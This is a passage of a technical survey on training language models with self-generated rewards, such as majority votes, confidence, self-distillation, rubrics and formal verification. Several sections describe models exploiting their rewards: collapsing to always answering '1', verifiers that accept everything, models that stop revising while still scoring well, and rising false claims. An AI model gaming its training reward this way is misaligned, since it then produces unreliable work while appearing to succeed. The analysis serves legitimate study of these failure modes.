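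This explanation suggests taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed. A model that answers 1 every time is then rewarded only on problems whose stored answer is 1. When Shafayat and colleagues tried this, training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary method at its best.

However, fixed labels don't protect a model from every kind of collapse. In one experiment, He and colleagues had a model write eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, scored the attempts once by majority vote, and then updated the model 1,024 times on those same attempts. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues had fixed only the labels and let the model keep writing new attempts, which probably explains the difference. He and colleagues present their result as confirmation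 of the theory, but the theory doesn't cover problems outside the training set.

### Small training sets

The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, training collapsed every time with 512 problems and never with 32.

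Their explanation is that a model can learn to be certain about a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL distance from the starting model was 0.057, about half the distance after training on 512 problems. The model also gains less from a shortcut such as always answering 1 when the set is small, because its answers to each individual problem soon agree and the reward then provides no further training signal.

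This makes intrinsic rewards better suited to *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the problems it has to answer, without seeing their solutions. When He and colleagues trained a model this way on 40 competition problems, its accuracy rose and stayed up on those problems and on a second competition.

### Where do the early gains come from?

On single problems, intrinsic rewards mostly made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one, with no change in correctness on the other 22.

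Yet training on wrong answers can improve a model on other problems. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on those answers anyway. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, but the model had improved on two sets of competition problems. The improvement can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems.

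Format is one possible explanation for higher scores, because a model that reliably finishes its solution and states its answer in the expected place scores higher without reasoning any better. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) included a useful control for this. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote its own problems and solved them. In arithmetic and algebra, where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, the solver was rewarded by majority vote. The control version rewarded only the correct format.

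| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% |
| Format reward only | 82.6% | 55.3% |
| Majority vote | 94.8% | 60.0% |

Format explains about 70% of the gain on linear equations but about 20% of the gain on multiplication. For programming, the model wrote both the problems and their unit tests, and the solver's reward was the share of tests its program passed. Accuracy on competition programming problems rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, but this experiment had no format control.

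Some results are hard to reconcile with pure sharpening. If majority-vote training never changed a model's majority answers, it could not raise the model's accuracy on the training problems above that of its original majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a majority-vote accuracy of 50.8% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. After He and colleagues trained it on these problems without the answers, 68.1% of its single attempts were correct. The difference amounts to about five problems on which the model's most common answer must have changed from wrong to right.

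Training a model on one problem can evidently change its answer to another, but how often this helps is uncertain. Shafayat et al. trained the same model on the same competition and found only limited gains over its original majority vote. He et al. also trained a model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which its most confident solutions were mostly wrong. It then solved two other problems that it had been getting wrong. But those two were also the ones that had changed from wrong to right in the single-problem runs, so the model was probably already close to solving them.

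### Using the collapse as a measurement

Under majority-vote training, some models collapse much sooner than others. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning stayed stable throughout. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning.

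Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which *reward accuracy* drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of attempts that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer. Below 1%, nearly all attempts agree on a wrong answer. Seven models from three families collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer gained more from training on true answers, and the collapse step predicted those gains at least as well as pass@k did. Finding the collapse steps took less than a fifth of the tokens needed for full training runs.

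He and colleagues also say that the test needs no known answers, but their definition of reward accuracy requires them, because it compares the vote with the true answer. A developer without answers might watch for when all attempts agree, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the model has collapsed or succeeded. Seven models are too few to establish how well the measure would work on other model families.

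### Asking the model to check instead

He and colleagues also compared a confidence reward with one based on the model's own verdicts. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 5 and 9 can reach 43 with 5 × 9 − 2. It takes some search to find such an expression but only a little arithmetic to check it.

Researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. In one version, the model was prompted to check each expression step by step, and its verdict became the reward. In another, the reward was average log-probability. Both models solved more new puzzles with self-verification. At around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model produced expressions that its own checks wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions rose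 throughout.

Self-verification therefore outlasted the confidence reward, but under favourable conditions. Checking a Countdown solution is close to running a fixed procedure, yet reward accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%. The result also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and went from solving more than 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. All of these verifiers relied on a prompt, without any training in verification.

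### Uncertainty as a weight, a filter or a trigger

When a model's uncertainty is used as the reward, it determines what the model learns. It could have a smaller role, such as determining how much the model learns from each attempt. Errors in the uncertainty estimate would then do less damage, provided that another signal determines what the model learns.

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*, use uncertainty as a weight. Their method, *reliability–uncertainty self-distillation*, is a form of on-policy distillation for questions without known answers:

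1. The model writes one attempt at a question.
2. A copy of the model reads the question and the finished attempt, with a warning that the attempt may be misleading. This copy is the teacher.
3. A judge, which is a frozen copy of the original model, rates the attempt from 1 to 5.
4. The student, which sees only the question, learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The weight of each attempt in this training is w = ½ · reliability + ½ · uncertainty.

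Reliability is the judge's rating, scaled from 0 to 1, multiplied by the judge's confidence in it. Confidence is 1 − H/ln 5, where H is the entropy of the judge's probabilities for the five ratings. Uncertainty is the student's average token entropy, also scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge gives an attempt a 5 with 95% probability and a 4 with 5%, and the student's uncertainty is 0.1. The confidence is 0.88 and the weight is 0.49. If the judge's probabilities are 70% and 30% instead, the weight drops to 0.36.

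Here the student's uncertainty increases the weight, whereas a confidence reward would penalise it. Pan and colleagues want the model to practise reasoning that seems sound but that it can't yet produce confidently. Across eleven benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 61.6% to 70.5%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 74.6% to 76.7%. They also tested other weights on the smaller model:

| Weight | Average accuracy |
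|---|---|
| Judge's rating only | 68.4% |
| Student's uncertainty only | 69.9% |
| Reliability only | 70.1% |
| Reliability and uncertainty | 70.5% |

Confidence and uncertainty added only about two of the 8.9 points gained. Weighting by the judge's rating alone had already gained 6.9, although the judge gave more than 99% of completed attempts a 4 or a 5, so this weighting treats them all nearly equally. Pan and colleagues didn't test equal weights, and they ran each variant only once, so the differences of less than a point among the last three rows mean little. Even with uncertainty used as a weight, accuracy peaked at step 150 and then declined while the student kept getting more certain.

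Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, tested uncertainty in another small role, as a tie-breaker between attempts with the same final answer. One of their signals is self-certainty. The other, which can be called entropy shape, favours solutions whose entropy varies widely overall but changes smoothly from one stretch to the next, a pattern that earlier work found in successful reasoning.

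One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B by majority vote on 30 competition problems, adding a bonus of at most 0.05 for attempts that had the majority answer and scored well on one of the signals. The bonus is small compared with the difference of 2 between the rewards for majority and minority answers. But when all attempts agree, only the bonus differs between them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales it up to the size of an ordinary reward difference. On three benchmarks outside the training problems, adding the bonus for entropy shape improved on plain majority-vote training by 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.9.

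The result was clearer when a program had already checked the answers. Gwak and Ritter collected correct solutions to older competition problems and trained the model to imitate them. Giving more weight to solutions with a favourable entropy shape raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 27.6% to 29.5%, a gain of 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.4). Weighting by self-certainty reached 28.1%. In a separate comparison, a language-model judge preferred correct solutions with high self-certainty to randomly chosen ones, but showed no such preference for solutions with a favourable entropy shape. The solutions a judge prefers may therefore not be the most useful for training.

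Uncertainty can also be used to filter training problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the original model's attempts agreed most. Majority-vote training on these problems didn't collapse in three passes, and accuracy came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true answers. The filter needs no answers, but it removes the hard problems, where a model most needs help. On the remaining problems, the reward soon reached about 0.9, which leaves little to learn. Confidence was less useful for choosing among solutions. When Gwak and Ritter submitted the most self-certain of several attempts, Qwen3-1.7B was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25.9% for a majority vote and 26.3% for a combination of the two.

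A third possibility is to use uncertainty to decide where to check more carefully. DeepSeekMath-V2's labelling procedure does something similar by sending some proofs whose score remains unsettled to an expert. A false alarm only leads to some extra checking, but a confident error never triggers a check. If 75% of attempts at the sequence problem agree on 1010, a rule that checks only problems with less than 60% agreement will miss the mistake. The same would happen with the grader in Dang and colleagues' main example, which was consistently wrong.

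All of these uses work best while a model's certainty still helps predict whether its answers are correct. Training that rewards certainty destroys this relationship, as happened with the model that always answered 1. There is therefore a good case for measuring uncertainty with a frozen copy of the model and never making certainty the main thing that training rewards.

### Could a verifier learn this way?

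All the training described so far in this section improves generators. Applying the same rewards to a verifier would mean rewarding it for giving a confident verdict or for agreeing with the majority of its own verdicts on the same solution.

The sharpening formula applies here too. Suppose a verifier accepts the answer 1010 in 60% of its readings. With β = 1, three full updates towards its majority verdict would raise this to 80%, 92% and 97%. The shortcut is also much easier to find, because a verdict has only two possible values. A verifier that accepts everything is perfectly consistent but has a J of 0. The balanced batches that Chen, Wang and colleagues used would prevent this, but building them requires known answers.

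The closest thing to a working example is the automatic labelling in DeepSeekMath-V2, which also relies on majority votes. But it started with a verifier already trained with expert feedback, so it doesn't show that agreement could train one from scratch.

Training a generator on uncertainty doesn't seem to improve its judgment much either. Gwak and Ritter tested their models on CriticBench, a benchmark that asks whether a given solution is correct. The model trained with the entropy-shape bonus was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% after plain majority-vote training and 67.8% before any training. A control model trained with a random bonus also scored 68.0%.

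More promising evidence comes from the judge that Pan and colleagues used. They had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, rate 200 of the same attempts. The judge's confidence explained 39% of the variation in GPT-5.6's ratings, compared with 21% for the judge's own ratings and 59% for the two together. GPT-5.6 can be wrong too, and the figures come from the same 200 attempts that Pan and colleagues used to fit the relationship. Still, a verifier's confidence may help to decide which of its verdicts to trust, even if it makes a poor reward.

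## What if one reference solution is not enough, or there is none?

A verifier that learns from one reference solution may learn to favour solutions that resemble it. For example, there are two correct proofs that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and they share almost no steps. The first factorises n² + n as n(n + 1). One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the product is even. The second treats even and odd n separately. If n is even, n² and n are both even, and if n is odd, both are odd, so the sum is even either way.

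Suppose self-trained verification uses the factorising proof as its only reference. The privileged teacher may treat the proof by cases as a mistake because it looks different, and the student then learns to criticise a valid argument. The teacher may also accept a wrong proof because it looks like the reference. For example, a proof might factorise and then claim "n + 1 is even, so the product is even", which is wrong because n + 1 is odd whenever n is even.

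When a problem has a final answer, relying on one reference solution does less harm, because the verdict reward accepts any route to the correct answer. Only the distillation then pushes the model towards one route. A proof has no final answer to compare, so nothing corrects the teacher if it treats a valid but unfamiliar route as wrong.

The closest evidence comes from work on training generators. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) compares teachers shown a full solution with teachers shown less specific hints, such as a strategy's name or the problem's category. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4B model and 1.6 points for an 8B model. This fits the worry about learning a single path, but the gains are small, and they don't show how often a verifier would reject a valid alternative solution.

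### What several references could add

A teacher with both proofs would recognise more valid routes. It could also separate what a proof needs from how someone happened to write it, since both proofs cover odd and even n but only one uses factorisation. A flawed proof would give the teacher a contrast. The flawed one above differs from the first proof in a single claim, and a critique should point to that claim.

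There is little direct evidence on the first of these benefits. Only one of the methods discussed here was tested with several correct solutions at once. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) gave a generator's teacher three solutions instead of one. Accuracy on a set of competition problems was 75.6% with three and 76.5% with one. However, the model wrote all three solutions itself, and they had the same final answer, so they may have taken the same approach. A better test would use proofs that experts chose for their differences, ideally with a verifier as the student.

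### Contrasting correct and incorrect attempts

Researchers have tested contrast more. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *RLCSD* that a reference solution mostly changes the teacher's style. They sorted tokens into task tokens, such as numbers and operators, and style tokens, such as "Wait" and "Therefore". Seeing the reference shifted the log-probability of style tokens by 0.263 on average, and that of task tokens by 0.083. A teacher that has just read a finished solution tends to write more briefly and reconsider less often, and the student learns to do the same.

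Their method, RLCSD, shows the teacher a correct solution and, separately, several incorrect ones. The prompt presents every one of them as the correct reference. For each token yₜ that the student wrote, the signal is

eₜ = ln P(yₜ | correct solution) − ln (average of P(yₜ | incorrect solution))

The contrast cancels any effect that correct and incorrect solutions both have on the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives "Therefore" a probability of 10% without a reference and 30% with either kind of solution. The correct solution alone would produce a signal of ln 3, or 1.10, but the contrast is 0. If the teacher gives the number 1010 in the sequence problem a probability of 5% after a correct solution and 60% after incorrect ones, the contrast is −2.48.

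RLCSD uses this signal to adjust GRPO's advantage at individual tokens. It adds 0.5 · tanh(eₜ/1.3), which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and prevents this from changing the advantage's sign. When two of eight attempts are correct, each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. The token 1010 would get −1.06, while a token with an equally strong signal in its favour would get −0.10. Training therefore discourages the mistake much more than the sound steps around it.

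The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 77.0% | 63.1% |
| RLCSD with only the correct solution | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| RLCSD with correct and incorrect solutions | 78.4% | 68.2% |

Using the reference without the contrast gave worse results than plain GRPO. Across four models, full RLCSD beat GRPO by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic puzzles, but by only 0.1 to 1.4 points on mathematics. Adding the contrast to two other self-distillation methods also improved their results, by at most 1.4 points on average.

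The cancellation is imperfect because, as *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) shows algebraically, any preference the teacher has under one reference but not the other stays in the signal. This could matter in practice because the correct solutions in these experiments came from a dataset while the incorrect ones were the student's own, so the two differed in style as well as correctness. If the student has made a correct attempt, it would match the incorrect one more closely than a dataset solution does.

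On the hardest problems, every attempt in the group fails, so none can serve as the correct reference. A solution from the dataset could be used instead, but RLCSD discards these groups anyway. Pan, Tao and colleagues argue that this loses nothing, since GRPO wouldn't learn from them either. But Maniparambil and colleagues point out that these are the problems where a model most needs extra supervision.

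*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes another method, which puts information from successful and failed attempts into the teacher's prompt so that the teacher can compare a new attempt with both. This method also requires a verifier to sort the attempts first, and if every attempt in a group is wrong, the prompt can include only failures.

### References that the model writes itself

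Three methods published in July and August 2026 need no supplied solution. Gkountouras and colleagues call theirs Canon. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, introduced U-OPSD, and Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, introduced CoDA. All three follow the same basic procedure:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program finds the most common final answer.
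2. One of the attempts with that answer becomes the reference.
3. A frozen copy of the model reads the reference and serves as the privileged teacher for the student.

They differ in the details:

| | U-OPSD | Canon | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | 8 | 32 | 10 |
| Agreement required | Half of the attempts | None | Two attempts |
| Attempt used as reference | Longest | Most confident | Shortest or random |
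| Text on which the student learns from the teacher | Attempts that disagree with the majority | All attempts | A new attempt |

When a majority vote serves as the reward, each attempt receives a single number. Here the vote selects a whole solution, so the student has something to learn at every token. This seems to make better use of the vote. On one set of competition problems, Canon raised a 4B model's accuracy from 66.0% to 76.5% in 1.2 hours of GPU time, while training with a majority-vote reward reached 70.3% in 8.1 hours.

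The next table compares self-written references with references known to be correct. Test problems and settings differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method and model | Before training | Self-written reference | Correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-OPSD, Qwen3-4B | 41.0% | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| U-OPSD, Qwen3-8B | 43.6% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Canon, Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 66.0% | 76.5% | 76.9% |
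| Canon, Qwen3-4B, graduate-level science | 43.9% | 54.6% | 62.5% |
| CoDA, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.7% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| CoDA, Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 54.6% | 54.8% |

Self-written references did about as well as correct ones everywhere except on the science questions. U-OPSD's lead of two or three points over correct references could come from small differences in set-up. Li and colleagues report the best of six checkpoints for both methods, with no repeated runs, and in their ablation experiments the default version of U-OPSD averages 57.1% on the 8B model instead of 54.3%. When the models reasoned at length before answering, the lead shrank to 0.9 points at 4B and disappeared at 8B.

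In Canon's controls, accuracy on the competition problems stayed at 66.6% when an empty placeholder replaced the reference, but rose to 69.9% with a solution to a different problem. About a third of the gain therefore doesn't require a solution to the same problem. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) also finds that solutions to other problems help. Self-trained verification still lacks a control that uses solutions to different problems.

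The studies differ on how much an answer alone helps. When the correct answers are known, *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* finds that an answer alone comes within 0.2 points of a full solution. In Canon, the majority answer alone produced a third of the gain, but in U-OPSD it left the model worse than before training. So it is hard to predict whether a verifier could learn from answers alone.

### When the majority is wrong

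A self-written reference is only as good as the vote behind it. Li and colleagues checked a sample of 64 training problems and found that about 13% of the majority answers were wrong. Gkountouras and colleagues sorted 1,493 results on individual problems by the state of the vote before training:

| Majority answer before training | Results | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with less than half of the votes | 239 | +21.5 points |
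| Correct, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, with less than half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 points |

The sequence problem, where six of eight attempts answer 1010, belongs in the last row. Such cases made up only 3% of the total here, but they would probably be more common on harder problems. More attempts don't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the model's tendency toward the same wrong answer.

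But Canon did more than strengthen existing majorities. On the competition problems, the model's majority-vote accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.5%, and its pass@32 from 85.5% to 90.4%.

Guo and colleagues studied how wrong majorities affect training over time. When the majority solution was the only guide, accuracy on one competition rose and then fell sharply late in training. Using known answers to remove every problem with a wrong majority made training much more stable but barely changed final average accuracy. CoDA's remedy, which doesn't need known answers, gently discourages tokens from minority attempts that have become more likely than they were in the original model. This made the decline more gradual and raised the 4B model's average by 0.9 points. The gain for the 1.7B model is either 0.8 or 1.8 points, because Guo and colleagues give two different averages without the remedy.

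On the sequence problem, this remedy would discourage the two correct attempts. Guo and colleagues accept that risk and keep the penalty small. Freezing the teacher may matter more for stability. When Gkountouras and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student, training collapsed within a few steps.

All three methods train generators. Shared errors are a bigger problem for a verifier, which is most useful when the generator's usual answer is wrong. If the teacher used the majority solution as its reference, it would show the student how to accept 1010 and reject 1347, and the verifier would learn the generator's mistakes instead of catching them.

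The reliability–uncertainty method of Pan, Wei and colleagues uses no vote and shows the teacher a single unchecked attempt as its reference. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was about 5.5 points higher with this method than when the teacher saw a response from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither reference was known to be correct, and the student may learn more easily from text like its own.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference likely

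Some tasks have a good reference answer but no program that can compare other answers with it. A medical explanation, for example, can be right in many different wordings. A developer can instead measure how likely the model finds the reference after its own reasoning. If x is the problem, c is the reasoning and y* is a reference of n tokens, the reward is

r(c) = (1/n) Σ ln π(y*ₜ | x, c, earlier tokens of y*)

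Suppose one attempt at the sequence problem works out the weights and another takes the plain average. The model gives the reference answer, 1347, a probability of 90% after the first attempt and 1% after the second. If we treat the answer as one token, the rewards are −0.11 and −4.61. This calculation doesn't need a program to extract an answer from either attempt, and it also works if the reference is a sentence.

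*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods of this kind. VeriFree uses the average log-probability above, while RLPR uses the average probability. A third method, JEPO, is named after Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of ln p is never greater than ln of the average p. If the reference has a probability of 90% after one line of reasoning and 10% after another, the average of ln p is −1.20 and ln of the average p is −0.69. Raising the average log-probability therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the model's overall chance of producing the reference.

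These rewards work less well when the reference is long, because most of its tokens hardly depend on the reasoning. Suppose good reasoning raises the probability of each of three tokens in a 100-token reference from 20% to 80%. This adds 4.16 to the sum of log-probabilities. If the same reasoning lowers the probability of one oddly worded token from 1% to 0.01%, the sum falls by 4.61, and the good reasoning scores worse than the bad.

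Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues found a real case in a task where a model had to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper. In one attempt, the model recognised that a section had moved and restructured the paragraph accordingly, but left out the section numbers. In another, it gave up. The plain average was higher for the second attempt, because the first made the token "2" in the reference less likely.

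Their solution is to give more weight to tokens that depend on the reasoning:

r(c) = Σ wⱼ · clip(pⱼ), with wⱼ = e^(ωσⱼ) / Σₖ e^(ωσₖ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of the reference's j-th token, σⱼ measures how much the model's certainty about that token varies between attempts, and ω sets how strongly the weights favour tokens with a high σⱼ. The clip function replaces very high and very low probabilities with fixed limits. With a lower limit of 5%, the oddly worded token in the example would count as 5% both times, so it would have no effect.

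*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (DRO) adds two safeguards. It trains only on problems where the reasoning makes a clear difference to the reference, and it rejects groups of attempts that fail basic requirements. The model itself writes these requirements as yes-or-no questions and checks that the reference satisfies them. Without these requirements, the model sometimes stopped revising paragraphs but still received high rewards.

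The table shows results on four tasks. For paragraph revision and medicine, the number is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against the untrained model, so 50 means no improvement.

| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medicine | Contracts (F1 score) | Finance (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
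| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Weighted probability | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Full DRO | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

The finance questions have short answers that a program can check. Training on that check reached 69.0%, so DRO did nearly as well as training on an ordinary verifiable reward. DRO also still worked with weaker references. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them, DRO won 57.4% of comparisons on paragraph revision and 55.1% on medicine.

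The reward can still favour a single route. If the reference is the factorising proof, reasoning by cases makes the reference text less likely and so earns a lower reward. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest averaging the reward over several references, but leave this to future work. An average could fail to separate a clear proof from a vague argument. Suppose a clear proof by cases gives one reference a probability of 80% and the other 10%, while a vague argument gives both 45%. Both average 45%. Rewarding only the best match would favour the clear proof, but it would also give the model more ways to earn an undeserved reward.

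### Rubrics instead of references

A *rubric* lists what a good answer should contain, usually with a weight for each item. For the proof about n² + n, the items might be that the argument covers both odd and even n and that each step follows. Both correct proofs would meet these criteria and the flawed one would not.

Developers commonly have a language model grade each attempt against a rubric. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) removed the grader and put the rubric in the privileged teacher's prompt. Showing a model the rubric raised its score by 31 to 46 percentage points, so the student had plenty to learn from the teacher.

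These rubrics come from RubricHub, a collection that an automated process generated, so no person wrote them question by question. Rezaei and colleagues trained four Qwen models on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions from the collection, and GPT-5.4 graded the results.

Training with the rubric teacher raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science. GRPO with GPT-4o mini as the grader gained 5.9 and 4.5 points, but needed about a million calls to the grader for the medical questions alone. With a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, GRPO scored 39.2% on the science questions, compared with 35.9% for the rubric teacher, and the two were level on the medical ones. On new RubricHub questions, seeing the rubric improved scores, but the rubric teacher's students gained only about 20% of that improvement in medicine and 11% in science.

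Rezaei and colleagues also compared a rubric with a reference response as the teacher's extra information. On the medical questions, a 3B model scored 27.4% with the rubric and 25.3% with the reference response, and a 7B model scored 36.8% and 34.0%. They suggest that a single response can leave out some of the criteria. But the same model wrote the reference response while it could see the rubric, so the result may not hold for an expert's answer.

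On reasoning benchmarks, the ranking can be reversed. In Pan, Wei and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, a different rubric-based method averaged 62.6%, compared with 65.0% for the teacher that saw the Llama model's responses. With Qwen3-8B, the two were practically equal. A rubric may be more useful for open-ended answers than for problems that require a long calculation.

A higher rubric score also doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model check the medical claims in the 7B model's responses. The share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 35.1% after training with the rubric teacher, and to 45.1% after GRPO. A verifier that learned from similar rubrics could become good at noticing omissions but still miss false claims.

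## What can running, proving and testing check?

When rubrics or self-written references are used, a model still does the judging. If a generator wrongly takes the limit in the sequence problem to be the plain average, another copy of the same model may well make the same mistake and accept 1010. A computer that adds up the terms can also go wrong, but for different reasons, so its errors seldom coincide with the model's. Yang and colleagues warn that the less feedback depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit and the more correlated its errors become.

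This independence covers how the machine carries out its instructions, but not the instructions themselves. If the model also writes the test, and the test expects the wrong answer of 1010, running it will confirm the mistake.

How training uses the result also matters. A generator can run a short program while it works on a problem and read the output, but it may misread or ignore what it reads. If the training software computes the reward from the output, the generator's mistakes in reading it can't change the reward. This makes the signal more reliable, but flaws in it also do more harm, because training reinforces every attempt that exploits a flaw in the reward, while a misread output spoils only one attempt.

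### Tasks that a model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, to train a model without any outside problems or grades. One model both proposes tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program adds up the digits of a number, so that the input 1347 gives the output 15. There are three kinds of task:

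- **Deduction:** Given the program and the input 1347, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** Given the program and the output 15, find an input that produces it. An answer of 69 is also correct, because its digits add up to 15 too.
- **Induction:** Given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The interpreter tests it on further pairs that the model hasn't seen.

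The interpreter runs the proposed programs to get the correct outputs. It rejects a program that produces an error, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs in two runs. The last check should exclude programs that behave randomly, but one that prints heads or tails at random would pass half the time.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts at its task that succeed, but it earns nothing if all attempts succeed or all fail. For example, it earns 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts.

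Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's score from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics benchmarks, although every training task was about a program. The trained model's combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people selected.

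The gain in mathematics looks less impressive next to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a sibling model trained to follow instructions, which scored 37.0% on the same benchmarks. The new training may therefore have partly brought out abilities that the model already had. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the combined average by only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a model trained on human-selected mathematics problems. The Llama model also occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found alarming. The interpreter couldn't prevent this because it checks only the answers.

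### Proving that a program is correct

Running a program shows what it does with one input. For example, a sorting program might reverse a list if the first number is greater than the last, and otherwise leave the list alone. It would give the right result for [1, 2, 3], for [3, 2, 2, 1] and for an empty list, but it would turn [2, 3, 1] into [1, 3, 2]. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the first three lists as its example of a typical set of tests.

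They replaced tests with *formal verification*, in which software proves that a program meets a mathematical specification for every permitted input. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification. Each attempt contains a program and the extra statements needed to prove it correct.
2. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, accepts or rejects each attempt.
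3. The solver learns to imitate one accepted attempt per specification.
4. A proposer reads twelve specifications, labelled from easy to impossible according to the solver's success rate, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty.

Verus is *sound*, meaning it accepts only programs that meet their specifications, so its false-positive rate is zero. But it isn't *complete*, so it sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't finish the proof. GRPO would have discouraged such programs, so Wilf and colleagues chose imitation, where missing a few correct solutions does little harm.

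The table shows the pass@1 of a 3-billion-parameter model. The original problems are the 274 that started the process, while MBPP and HumanEval contain problems that the model hadn't trained on.

| Training | Original problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| With self-made problems | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| With self-made problems, but no verification of solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

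Without verification, the solver imitated its wrong attempts along with the right ones, and the self-made problems were useless or harmful. Alternating between proposing and solving also helped. When Wilf and colleagues spread 1,000 new specifications over five rounds instead of one, accuracy on the original problems rose from 21.0% to 42.3%.

### What a formal proof leaves open

Formal proofs used to take experts years, but models have made them much faster to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) briefly mentions a Lean proof obtained with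 Claude.

A person can trust the result without reading the 13 million lines. The theorem fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The person only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express this, because Lean checks the proof.

Software has seen similar progress. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project built on *fuzz testing*, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz testing can't try every input, since there are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of ten bytes alone. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB for 239 fuzz-test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic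 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

A program that never crashes can still compute the wrong thing. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can leave out something important. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

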